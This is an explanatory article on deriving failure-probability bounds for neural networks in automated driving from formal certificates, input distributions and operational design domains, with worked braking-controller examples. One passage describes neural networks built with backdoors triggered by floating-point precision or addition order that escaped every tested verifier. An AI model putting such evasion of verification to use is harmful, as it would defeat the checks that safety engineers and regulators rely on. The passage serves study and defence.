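# Bounding failure probability over an operational design domain from certified regions and an input distribution

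## Operational design domains, input distributions and certified regions

A formal certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network behaves as specified on every input in some set, such as all images that differ only slightly from one photograph of a stop sign. The network's failure probability is the share of the inputs it receives in service that it will get wrong. Deriving a failure probability from certificates requires a description of the conditions of use, the probabilities of inputs under those conditions, and a record of the sets on which a proof succeeded. Vehicle standards supply the description, software reliability engineering supplies the idea of assigning probabilities to inputs, and formal verification supplies the proofs.

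Regulators of driverless vehicles care about risk across the whole operating domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk within the vehicle's operating domain that exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. These rules rest on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and a proof about one stop sign would be a very small part of that argument.

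### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the set of conditions under which it is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, reproduces the standard definition from the engineering society SAE International. The conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. ASAM, an industry body that is developing a format for ODD descriptions, gives the examples of a motorway chauffeur, which might be limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions, and a slow shuttle, which might be limited to fixed urban routes that it shares with pedestrians and cyclists.

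ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying ODDs, sorts their conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environment (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Limits can be numerical. For example, the ODD of a system that can handle only light rain should specify rainfall under 2.5 mm per hour. Limits can also depend on each other. For instance, a system may drive at 70 km/h on dry roads but only 40 km/h in rain. During a drive, the vehicle or a dispatcher compares current conditions with the ODD. If the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, it should hand over control, switch to a degraded mode or stop safely.

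An ODD determines whether a given moment of driving is inside or outside it, but does not specify how often each permitted condition occurs. If two operators ran the same shuttle under the same ODD, which permits light rain, one in Bergen and one in Seville, the Bergen shuttle would spend far more of its hours in the rain. ISO distinguishes the system's specification from the "target operational domain", the real-world conditions where the system will run, but that is also a set of conditions without frequencies.

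The omission can be deliberate. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives an ODD automatically from recorded operation. The procedure merges near-identical records and keeps the number of visits to each condition as supporting evidence, but these counts don't affect the shape of the domain. A condition met once therefore counts as much as one met ten thousand times. The method also gives each condition a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which is easily mistaken for a probability, and uses a threshold to decide whether the condition is in the domain.

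### The input distribution

Software reliability engineers faced the same gap long before neural networks were used in cars. Any sizeable program accepts far more combinations of inputs than testers can try. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) proposed treating the inputs that arrive in service as random draws, and called the specification of the inputs and their relative frequencies an operational profile. Testers choose test cases in proportion to those frequencies, then use the failures they observe to make a statistical claim about failures in the field.

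*Input distribution* here means the same as operational profile, which is the set of probabilities with which inputs or scenarios occur in use. For example, in course slides on a telephone service, Musa (1999) gave a probability of 0.18 to an answered voice call with no pager involved, 0.17 to the same call unanswered and 0.15 to a fax call. Other operations made up the remaining 0.50.

The profile depends on how the program is used. *Guidelines for statistical testing*, a City University handbook, points out that operating systems have very different profiles from one user to the next, so the same code can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another. A failure probability is therefore incomplete without its input distribution.

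Musa estimated that building a profile takes between a person-week and a person-year, with an average of about two person-months for a project with ten developers. Engineers could describe the use of the programs he considered as a list of operations, but no such list exists for a network that reads camera images. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore treat the profile as a probability density over all possible inputs and have to estimate that density from data.

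### Failure probability per input

With a distribution in hand, the definition of failure probability is short. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of the input distribution at input *x*, and let *F*(*x*) equal 1 if the network fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is

λ = ∫ *F*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*,

where the integral runs over all inputs in the domain. The function *F* picks out the inputs on which the network fails, and the integral adds up their probability. Where inputs are discrete the integral becomes a sum. If Musa's telephone software failed on every fax call and on nothing else, λ would be 0.15.

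Dong and colleagues call this quantity the probability of misclassification per random input. It is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong over a long run of independent draws. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the same expression as a sum and call it generalisation error, the machine-learning term. They equate it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. Probability of failure on demand suits equipment that sits idle until a demand arises, such as a reactor protection system. Demands on such equipment are far enough apart to be roughly independent.

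A camera network has no such natural unit, so someone has to decide what counts as one input. If it is a single frame, λ is a probability per frame, and multiplying by the frame rate gives an average failure rate. At ten frames a second, a failure probability of one in a million per frame gives 0.036 failed frames per hour, or one in about 28 hours. Similarity between neighbouring frames doesn't change this average, but it does affect how failures cluster in time. The same rate could mean an isolated failed frame about every 28 hours or a burst of a hundred consecutive failed frames about every 2,800 hours, and the difference matters greatly for a braking system. *Guidelines for statistical testing* deals with correlated readings by treating a whole stretch of operation as one input. Two variables read over 100 cycles then form a single point in 200 dimensions, and λ becomes a probability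 per stretch.

The analyst also chooses which mistakes *F* counts. Dong and colleagues use the example of a traffic-light classifier, where calling a red light green is dangerous but calling a green light red is a nuisance. An analyst who cares about safety can set *F* to 1 only for the dangerous mistakes, without changing the rest of the definition. Either way, a person or procedure must determine the right answer for each input.

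### What a verifier takes in and returns

Testing evaluates *F* one input at a time. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to check infinitely many inputs at once. The annual competition for these programs has standardised the task. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) explains that the verifier receives a network, a precondition that defines a set of inputs, a postcondition that the outputs should satisfy, and a time limit. For example, an instance might consist of a classifier of handwritten digits, an image of a digit, and a threshold ε for how far each pixel may change. The postcondition then requires the classifier to assign the original digit to every image in the set.

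The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition. There are three possible results:

- The property holds: the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists.
- The property fails, and the verifier returns a counterexample.
- The verifier runs out of time or gives up, and the question stays open.

α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2026, passes the entire input set through the network layer by layer to compute bounds that the outputs cannot exceed. If the bounds rule out every wrong answer, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and none for an unresolved problem, but deducts 150 points for a wrong result because users rely on the answers.

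A certified region is a set of inputs for which the verifier returned the first of these results, and *C* is the union of the certified regions. An input's being outside *C* is only weak evidence that the network fails on it. The network may behave correctly throughout a region where the verifier ran out of time, and a single counterexample is enough to prevent an otherwise sound region from being certified.

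The certificates themselves are limited by rounding and by problem size. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, and Ladner and colleagues concede that the classification of inputs very close to a decision boundary can depend on the details of the computation. In 2023 Bensalem and colleagues described the available methods as restricted either in the number of neurons or in the number of input dimensions that may vary, and concluded that existing work could not provide provable guarantees for real systems. The 2026 competition did include image networks such as VGG-16 and vision transformers, though each instance still concerns one specified set of inputs.

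### Three input spaces

The word "input" covers at least three kinds of object in this literature, and certified regions look different in each.

| Input space | One point | A typical certified region |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | One camera image | A ball around an image: every pixel may change by at most ε |
| Physical states | One set of measured quantities, such as gap and closing speed | A box: gap 40 to 45 m, closing speed 3 to 4 m/s |
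| Scenario parameters | One concrete traffic situation | A box: another car cuts in 15 to 20 m ahead, at 80 to 90 km/h, in light rain |

The "ball" in the first row is a box under the usual measure of distance, which is the largest change in any one pixel. Its certificate shows that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball. Showing that the answer is also correct, a property called astuteness, needs a separate argument. Physical states are the easiest of the three for a verifier because they have few variables. A long-standing benchmark in the competition uses networks for aircraft collision avoidance that take five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

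Scenario parameters are the closest to the language of an ODD. Christensen and colleagues describe the usual distinction between a logical scenario, which gives ranges (night, rain above zero), and a concrete one, which gives a value for each parameter. A box of scenario parameters is thus a logical scenario, and a certificate for it would cover every concrete scenario inside. But the network's inputs are pixels, or quantities that other software has computed from pixels, so a proof about the scenario box needs a mathematical model of everything between the parameters and those inputs: the optics, the other car, the vehicle's own motion. The proof applies to the real system only to the extent that this model is accurate.

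The same mismatch affects probabilities. Traffic records and weather data can show how common light rain is, but they don't provide a probability density over individual images. An analyst can't simply multiply a certificate in pixel space by a frequency in scenario space, but has to bring both into one space first, which is much of the practical difficulty.

### Volume and probability

Reporting coverage by volume can be badly misleading, even when the operational design domain and the certified regions are in the same space. Volume coverage is the fraction of the parameter range, or of the grid cells, on which the verifier succeeded.

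A hypothetical ODD has one parameter, rain from 0 to 2.5 mm per hour. In this example, 90% of driving is at 0.25 mm per hour or less, including dry weather, and the other 10% is spread over the rest of the range. One team certifies its network from 0 to 0.25 mm per hour, and another certifies a different network from 0.25 to 2.5.

| Certified range (mm per hour) | Share of volume | Share of probability |
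|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.25 to 2.5 | 90% | 10% |

By volume the second team is nine times better. In service its network spends nine-tenths of its time where nobody has proved anything.

Real usage can be about as lopsided. *Guidelines for statistical testing* discusses an AT&T telephone system for which Musa reported that 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of the use. Failures are uneven too. The handbook defines the size of a fault as the probability that a randomly drawn input triggers it, and cites a study of field data in which about 30% of faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Counting those faults, or measuring the volume of the inputs that trigger them, would therefore tell us little about how often the software fails.

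For images, the volume of the certified region is not a meaningful measure of coverage. A handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. A ball that lets every pixel move by 0.1 spans at most a fifth of the range in each dimension, so it fills at most 0.2 to the power 784 of the space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Certified balls of this size around all 60,000 training images would together fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴² of the space. Almost all of the remaining volume is visual noise that no one will ever write on paper. The probability that the next digit falls inside a certified ball therefore depends on the input distribution and cannot be inferred from the volume.

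Dong and colleagues set out to bridge this gap between local evidence about robustness and claims about a whole system. A verifier can return ten thousand correct certificates, but each covers only its own region, which leaves open what they jointly imply about how often the network will fail over the whole domain.

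## The basic inequality and the error left inside certified regions

Any collection of certificates divides the input domain into two parts: the union *C* of the certified regions, and the rest. Each part contributes to the failure probability λ, and three numbers determine the total:

- The uncertified mass *m* is the probability that an input from the input distribution falls outside *C*.
- The inside error *e* is the probability of failure given that the input lies in *C*.
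- The outside error *r* is the probability of failure given that the input lies outside *C*.

An input lies in *C* with probability 1 − *m*, and the network then fails with probability *e*. It lies outside with probability *m*, and the network then fails with probability *r*. By the law of total probability,

λ = *e*(1 − *m*) + *rm*.

This equation is exact, whatever the network, the shape of the regions or the method of verification. In practice an analyst has upper limits rather than exact values. Without any evidence about behaviour outside *C*, *r* could be as high as 1, which gives

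λ ≤ *e*(1 − *m*) + *m* ≤ *e* + *m*.

The middle expression equals λ if the network fails on every input outside *C*. Real networks rarely do, so the bound is usually loose. But we can't derive a smaller bound from *m* and *e* alone, because a network that fails everywhere outside *C* could have the same certificates.

When *e*, *r* and *m* are all upper limits and the limit on *r* is smaller than the limit on *e*, overstating *m* lowers the result of the exact formula, which is unsafe. The slightly larger expression *e* + *rm* avoids this problem because it increases with all three numbers.

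Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, give the case *e* = 0 as an illustration. Their inputs lie on a line with uniform probability, and a verifier has certified short intervals around some of them. If the intervals leave a share ε of the line uncovered, the failure probability is at most ε. (The text calls ε a lower bound, but the formula correctly makes it an upper one.)

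### Overlapping regions

Certified balls around similar images can overlap, and adding up their probabilities counts the overlap twice. Suppose one region has probability 0.5, another has 0.4, and their overlap has 0.2. Together they cover 0.7, so *m* is 0.3, but adding 0.5 and 0.4 would give an *m* of only 0.1. Double counting always underestimates *m*, which makes the network look safer than it is. Analysts can avoid it by dividing the space into cells that do not overlap, or by checking whether each sampled input lies in at least one region.

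When certified regions overlap, their union can have a higher error rate than any of them. Suppose that two regions each have probability 0.10 and that their overlap has probability 0.09. Suppose also that the overlap contains no failures, and that the rest of each region contains failures with total probability 0.001. Each region then has an error rate of 1%, but their union has probability 0.11 and contains failures with total probability 0.002, so its error rate is about 1.8%.

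### A braking controller in motorway cut-ins

A hypothetical neural network controls a car's brakes when another car cuts in on a motorway. Each input is a cut-in, described by the gap to the other car and the closing speed. Failure means a collision with that car. A verifier has certified boxes of gap and closing speed that contain 97% of cut-ins, so *m* = 0.03. The remaining 3% mostly have short gaps and high closing speeds.

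Two cut-ins with the same gap and closing speed can end differently because the radar's measurement error is random, so *F*(*x*) can lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the verifier has proved that the car avoids a collision if the radar misjudges the gap by at most half a metre. Suppose also that the chance of a larger error is at most 10⁻⁴ in every certified state. Then the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ at every input in *C*, and the analyst can set *e* = 10⁻⁴ regardless of which certified cut-ins are most common.

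Researchers already attempt such proofs for small control systems. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Its designers combine the controller, the system's dynamics and the safety constraints into a single network. The verifier must show, for every state in a bounded space, that the constraints hold and that the system never leaves the safe set once inside.

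| Evidence outside *C* | Calculation | Bound on λ |
|---|---|---|
| None (*r* = 1) | 0.0001 × 0.97 + 1 × 0.03 | 0.0301 |
| Tests support *r* = 0.01 | 0.0001 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03 | 0.000397 |

The bound falls from about 0.030, or one collision in 33 cut-ins, to about 0.0004, or one in 2,500. This takes only 299 failure-free cut-ins, drawn independently at random from the uncertified 3%. They support *r* = 0.01 with 95% confidence, because if *r* were 0.01 or more, the chance of passing all 299 tests would be below 5%. Without certificates, supporting a total of 0.0004 would take about 7,500 failure-free cut-ins drawn from all traffic. The certificates reduce the number of tests this much only if *m* and *e* are right.

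While *r* is 1, even proofs that reduced *e* to zero inside *C* would only lower the bound from 0.0301 to 0.0300. Once tests support *r* = 0.01, *e* accounts for about a quarter of the bound.

A target of 10⁻⁶ is much harder to meet. With *r* = 1, the verifier would have to cover all but one in a million cut-ins, weighted by how often they occur. If *m* stays at 0.03, *r* must be below about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, and showing this would take roughly 90,000 failure-free tests outside *C*. Even then the target would not be met here, because the error inside *C* alone contributes 97 times the target. Another option is to hand control to a simpler fallback system outside *C*, in which case that system's failure rate replaces *r*.

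### Constant answers and correct answers

A valid proof rules out the kind of failure its property describes, in the mathematical model that the verifier analysed. The inside error *e* covers every other failure in *C*. If these failures have several possible causes, *e* is at most the sum of the causes' probabilities, each calculated for inputs in *C*, even if the causes are related. In the cut-in example, the whole 10⁻⁴ comes from the radar, and the other terms are assumed to be zero. An analyst can also calculate *e* cell by cell, weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it.

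For image classifiers, the most basic gap is that a constant answer can be wrong. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image. A verifier could certify its robustness everywhere, so *m* would be zero, but if only one image in ten shows a dog, *e* is 0.9. The certificate should therefore establish astuteness, which requires the classifier to give the true label throughout the region.

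The gap can be large in ordinary networks too. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports results under exact arithmetic for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Of the test images, 46.12% have a robustness certificate, but only 35.95% are both certified and correctly classified. About 22% of the certified images therefore have a stable but wrong answer, compared with only about 0.4% for a network trained on the MNIST digits. An analyst with labelled images can discard the regions whose central image the network gets wrong, which removes the error from *e* but increases *m*.

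Even if the central image is labelled correctly, a nearby image might show something else. This is usually ruled out by assuming r-separation, which means that differently labelled inputs lie at least a minimum distance apart. Let that distance be 2*s* (the literature writes 2*r*, but *r* here is the outside error). A ball of radius *s* around a correctly labelled image then can't contain an input with a different true label, so an answer that is constant throughout the ball is also correct throughout it.

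*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that for data separated in this way, there is a classifier that is correct throughout the ball of radius *s* around every data point, though any particular trained network may not be. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, *s* in real image collections is normally three to seven times the radius that robustness studies use.

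That margin is reassuring, but it comes from finite collections, and adding more images can reduce the smallest distance between differently labelled ones but never increase it. Handwriting also includes shapes halfway between a 1 and a 7. The bound should therefore account for the assumption with a term equal to the probability that an input in *C* has a different true label from the centre of its region. To estimate this term, people could label a random sample of inputs that fall in *C*. If 3,000 such inputs produced no mismatch, the term would be below about 0.001 with 95% confidence.

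Larger balls make mismatches more likely. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) presents an attack that changes what a handwritten digit depicts without changing the classifier's decision. Against certified defences, the attack can reduce true accuracy to the level of random guessing. That accuracy doesn't give an estimate of *e*, because the attack selects its images and *e* is an average over the images that occur in use. But the result shows that an analyst who enlarges the balls to reduce *m* can't assume that *e* will stay the same.

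Zhao and colleagues point out that people may label the same image differently, which leaves an error that no classifier can remove. If people split evenly between two labels on one image in 1,000 within *C*, *e* is at least 0.0005 for any network.

### Incomplete properties and unmodelled disturbances

A proof can also cover too little of what safety requires. Ladner and colleagues describe an object detection benchmark in which the property holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the object under every permitted disturbance. A detector could satisfy this property and still report a second object that isn't there, which might make a car brake unnecessarily.

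The braking controller has a similar gap. Its certificate covers collisions with the car in front, but a hard stop can also cause a collision from behind. Suppose this happens in one of every 2,000 certified cut-ins. If failure includes such collisions, *e* rises from 0.0001 to 0.0006, and the bound rises from about 0.0004 to 0.0009, assuming the tests that gave *r* = 0.01 also counted them. Proving more about front collisions would not help, so the engineers would have to add the missing requirement to the property or measure how often the network violates it.

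Even when the property is complete, the verifier may model disturbances as smaller than they really are. Another benchmark in the competition, for cameras on indoor robots, includes movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations as small as 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a moving vehicle will shake much more than that, so a certificate covering only such small disturbances would support almost no claim about driving.

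The number to add is the probability that a disturbance exceeds the modelled limits, given an input in *C*. For the braking controller, this is the 10⁻⁴ chance that the radar error exceeds half a metre. The network may still work correctly with some larger errors, so the true contribution could be smaller. Allowing for a radar error of up to a metre in the proof would reduce *e*, but the verifier would probably certify fewer boxes, and *m* would rise. The change helps only if *rm* grows by less than *e* falls.

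### Floating-point arithmetic

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in the common 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 comes to 1 in both formats. A property proved for the mathematical network can therefore fail in the program that runs.

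Murray measured how much this matters for a certifier that compares the network's lead for its chosen answer with the most that a small change in the input could reduce that lead. Although the certifier is formally verified and uses exact fractions, Murray found false certificates for all three image networks when the networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic. These involved image changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size, far too small to matter in practice. A search around the certified test images found no false certificates at the networks' standard radii, which range from 0.141 to 0.3.

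The result changed when Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. But the search found misclassified images within the certified radius for 24 of the approved images, or 0.25%. The share was 2.5% for Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. The search was incomplete, so the true shares could be higher.

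These percentages are not values of *e*, because a false certificate means that at least one input in the region fails, and that input may be extremely unlikely. The cautious response is to remove the whole region from *C*. For the altered MNIST network, this would raise *m* by about 0.0024 on the test images, but undiscovered false certificates would remain.

Murray's own certifier adds a proven limit on the rounding error to its check and rejects every known false certificate. The price is a higher share of images without a certificate:

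| Test images | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.26% | 4.50% | 4.35% |
| Fashion MNIST | 16.35% | 17.84% | 17.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.88% | 81.10% | 67.05% |

The measurements in the last column come from running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. Protection against rounding sacrifices almost nothing for MNIST but a lot for CIFAR-10, even with the measurements, partly because the method's general estimate of the network's sensitivity is already loose for CIFAR-10.

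Rounding can cause much more error in a network designed to exploit it. Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors triggered by the computing environment rather than by the image. One network classified 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Others depended on the order of additions, which can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of images processed together. Every verifier in the study missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order-based ones. In an environment that triggers the backdoor, *e* for such a network would be close to 1.

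One alternative is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding, but general-purpose tools are not ready for that. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, an incorrect one in 3%, and none in the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong.

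For an ordinarily trained network on fixed hardware, Murray's results suggest that the rounding term is very small at useful radii. But the certificate may not apply to the running program if the network is of unknown origin or moves between computers.

### Doubt about the certificate

An inside error of 10⁻⁴ is a frequency that allows about 100 collisions over a million certified cut-ins. A one-in-10,000 chance that the certificate is invalid describes the analyst's uncertainty. It means there will most likely be no collisions inside *C*, with a small chance of very many. The average number of collisions is similar in both cases, but the consequences for a fleet are very different.

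Let *q* be the probability that the certificate for *C* is invalid. In the worst case, an invalid certificate leaves the network failing on every input in *C*. If the evidence for *r* doesn't rely on the certificate, the probability of failure on the next input is at most

(1 − *m*)[(1 − *q*)*e* + *q*] + *rm*,

which is less than *e* + *q* + *rm*. For the braking controller with *r* = 0.01, a *q* of 0.001 raises the bound from about 0.0004 to 0.0014. A *q* of 0.01 raises it to about 0.010, so that almost the entire bound consists of doubt about the proof.

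Zhao and colleagues instead express the doubt as a separate confidence level. They state that the failure probability is below ε with confidence θ, and the remaining 1 − θ covers the possibilities that the verifier is faulty or that neighbouring inputs have different true labels. They regard quantifying this doubt rigorously as an open problem and suggest using expert judgement and records of the tools' reliability.

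In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 1 incorrect result and 3,164 solved problems for α,β-CROWN, and 94 incorrect results and 2,637 solved problems for NeuralSAT. The incorrect results include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Some false proofs may also go uncounted, because when tools disagree, the organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

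*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addressed that weakness with 26 networks trained with 206 known counterexamples hidden from the usual search methods. Any tool that "proved" one of these cases had to be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

An error rate from a competition can't simply serve as *q*, because errors may be isolated or shared. If a tool makes isolated mistakes in one of every 3,000 proofs, 10,000 certified boxes will include about three false ones. The analyst can treat their probability mass as uncertified and add it to *m*. A shared bug, however, can invalidate all 10,000. Zhou and colleagues describe such a case from the 2023 competition, where a fault involving an external solver caused Marabou to report success on every problem in one benchmark.

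A second verifier may catch a programming mistake of this kind, but it will not help if both tools assume exact arithmetic. Checking each proof with a small independent program has the same limitation. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Testing inside *C* can reduce the doubt much further. Suppose that *q* is 0.001 and that the controller handles 1,000 independent certified cut-ins without failing. If the certificate is invalid and the true failure probability in *C* is *f*, the chance of passing all 1,000 tests and then failing on the next cut-in is *f*(1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is at most about 0.00037 for any *f*. Multiplying this by *q* and dividing by the overall probability of passing the tests leaves less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to add to *e*, compared with 0.001 before the tests. This calculation is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference,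 the method that Zhao and colleagues use. The method assumes the least favourable prior beliefs compatible with the evidence.

The result depends on the tests resembling real use. A thousand successful runs on a laboratory computer would not reveal a backdoor that activates only on the car's computer. They also provide little information about *e*, since a controller that fails once in 10,000 cut-ins has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 runs.

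### Are only statistical guarantees achievable?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that the realistic goal for systems with learned components is a statistical guarantee that the error is at most ε, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. They consider a deterministic guarantee, which would rule out failure altogether, infeasible because the environment is uncertain. They also say that there are no practical methods for obtaining tight probabilistic guarantees, which would rule out failure with a stated probability.

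A 2023 proposal resembles the division of the domain into the certified region *C* and the rest. A monitor groups recorded data into boxes and accepts a decision only if the network's behaviour falls in a box that represents good past behaviour. One calculation bounds the error within each box, and another bounds the probability that future inputs fall outside the boxes. The proposal left combining the two bounds for future work.

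If one procedure gives a limit on *e* and another gives a limit on *m*, each with 97.5% confidence, then by the basic inequality the sum of the two limits is an upper bound on λ with at least 95% confidence. If each box has its own error limit, those limits need higher confidence as the number of boxes grows. With 1,000 boxes, each would need about 99.9975% confidence to keep the same overall confidence.

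The inequality also supports their rejection of deterministic guarantees for systems on the road. A guarantee that λ is zero requires *e* = 0, and either *m* = 0 or *r* = 0. A verifier can sometimes cover the whole state space of a small control system, which makes *m* zero, but sensor faults and errors in the physical model still contribute to *e*. For a camera network, *m* is also above zero.

Proofs can contribute to a numerical guarantee, so the position of Bensalem and colleagues is too strong if it denies this. If the input distribution is given and *e* has a proved limit, then λ ≤ *e* + *m* follows by deduction, without a confidence level. For a real road, the distribution comes from data, so *m* is uncertain and the final bound is statistical, as they maintain. But a valid proof covers the network's behaviour throughout *C* without sampling, so the statistical work can concentrate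 on *m*, *r* and the disturbances that the proof leaves out.

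## Computing the bound when the distribution is given

The basic inequality requires *m*, the probability that an input falls outside the certified regions. If the formula for the input distribution is known and correct, a computer can calculate *m* without sampling for regions of a simple shape.

An early method, from *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019), uses a single region, an ellipsoid around the average input that contains a known share *p* of the probability. If a proof covers the whole ellipsoid, the network fails with probability at most 1 − *p*. For two inputs with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, an ellipse that reaches about three standard deviations from the centre contains 99% of the probability, so a proof over it limits the failure probability to 1%. But one failure near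 the edge of the ellipse blocks the proof, even if the network is correct everywhere else. Later methods divide the domain into cells and try to prove something about each one.

### Split, prove, integrate

Probabilistic verification means proving limits on how often a network's output has some property, under a stated input distribution. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, do this by repeated splitting. Applied to failure, their algorithm works as follows:

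1. Start with one box-shaped cell, the whole input domain. The failure probability λ lies somewhere between 0 and 1.
2. Take the undecided cells with the largest probabilities and bound the network's output over each. For this step the experiments use CROWN, a fast method that replaces each nonlinear part of the network with straight-line upper and lower limits.
3. If the output bounds rule out failure, mark the cell safe. If they rule out correct behaviour, mark it unsafe. Otherwise it stays undecided.
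4. Integrate the density over the newly decided cells. Subtract the probability of the safe ones from the upper limit on λ, and add the probability of the unsafe ones to the lower limit.
5. Cut each undecided cell in two along one input, and return to step 2.

Let *S* be the union of the cells marked safe and *U* the union of those marked unsafe. Then at every stage

P(*U*) ≤ λ ≤ 1 − P(*S*).

The network fails everywhere in *U*, so λ is at least P(*U*). It fails nowhere in *S*, so λ is at most the probability of everything outside *S*. The cells don't overlap, so their probabilities add up. If we take *S* as the certified region *C*, the upper limit is *m*, which is the basic inequality with *e* = 0 and *r* = 1. For a real system, we still have to add radar errors, rounding and the other contributions to *e*.

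The user can stop at any time and keep valid limits. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the two limits converge on the true value if the inputs exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe have zero probability and the splitting rule eventually cuts every input range. Their fastest rule estimates which cut will tighten the output bounds most, but it doesn't satisfy the second condition. A variant that periodically cuts the longest side satisfies it and runs at a similar speed.

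### An example with seven cells

A hypothetical braking controller, poorer than the earlier one, takes two inputs, the gap to the other car (0 to 80 m) and the closing speed (0 to 20 m/s). Suppose the two are independent in the cut-ins it encounters. The gap is under 10 m in 2% of cut-ins, 10 to 20 m in 30%, 20 to 40 m in 28% and 40 to 80 m in 40%. The closing speed is under 10 m/s in 90% of cut-ins, 10 to 15 m/s in 8% and 15 to 20 m/s in 2%. Each cell combines one gap range with one speed range, and its probability is the product of their shares.

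The verifier can't decide the whole domain, so the algorithm cuts it at a gap of 40 m. The verifier then proves that the part with longer gaps is safe at every speed, which lowers the upper limit on the failure probability from 1 to 0.60. A second cut at 20 m leaves two undecided cells with probabilities 0.28 and 0.32. The algorithm cuts the more probable cell, which has gaps below 20 m, at a speed of 10 m/s, but the verifier again can't decide either part.

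The next two cuts are more productive. Cutting the slower part at a gap of 10 m yields a safe cell with probability 0.27, and cutting the 20 to 40 m cell at 10 m/s yields another with probability 0.252. Together they reduce the upper limit to 0.078. The largest undecided cell, with probability 0.032, covers short gaps and high speeds. Cutting it at 15 m/s shows that the controller fails throughout the faster half.

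| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Result | Probability | Share of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 | 0 to 20 | Safe | 0.4000 | 50% |
| 10 to 20 | 0 to 10 | Safe | 0.2700 | 6.25% |
| 20 to 40 | 0 to 10 | Safe | 0.2520 | 12.5% |
| 20 to 40 | 10 to 20 | Undecided | 0.0280 | 12.5% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 to 15 | Undecided | 0.0256 | 6.25% |
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | Undecided | 0.0180 | 6.25% |
| 0 to 20 | 15 to 20 | Unsafe | 0.0064 | 6.25% |

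After six cuts, the controller fails in at least 0.64% and at most 7.8% of cut-ins. With a uniform density, the same seven results would give limits of 6.25% and 31.25%, because short gaps and high speeds make up a much larger share of the area than of the traffic. The density also determines the order in which the algorithm examines cells. Under a uniform density, it would examine the 20 to 40 m cell at high speed next, because that cell would be twice as probable as any other undecided cell. Under the actual density, that cell is only slightly more probable than the next most probable one.

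### Which densities the method can integrate

The method needs a formula for the probability of a box. Many distributions have one, including discrete distributions, mixtures of simple distributions, and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from the dependence of each variable on a few others. If the inputs are correlated Gaussians, the analyst must write them as a linear transformation of independent Gaussians and add that transformation to the neural network as an extra first layer. The algorithm can then split the independent variables instead.

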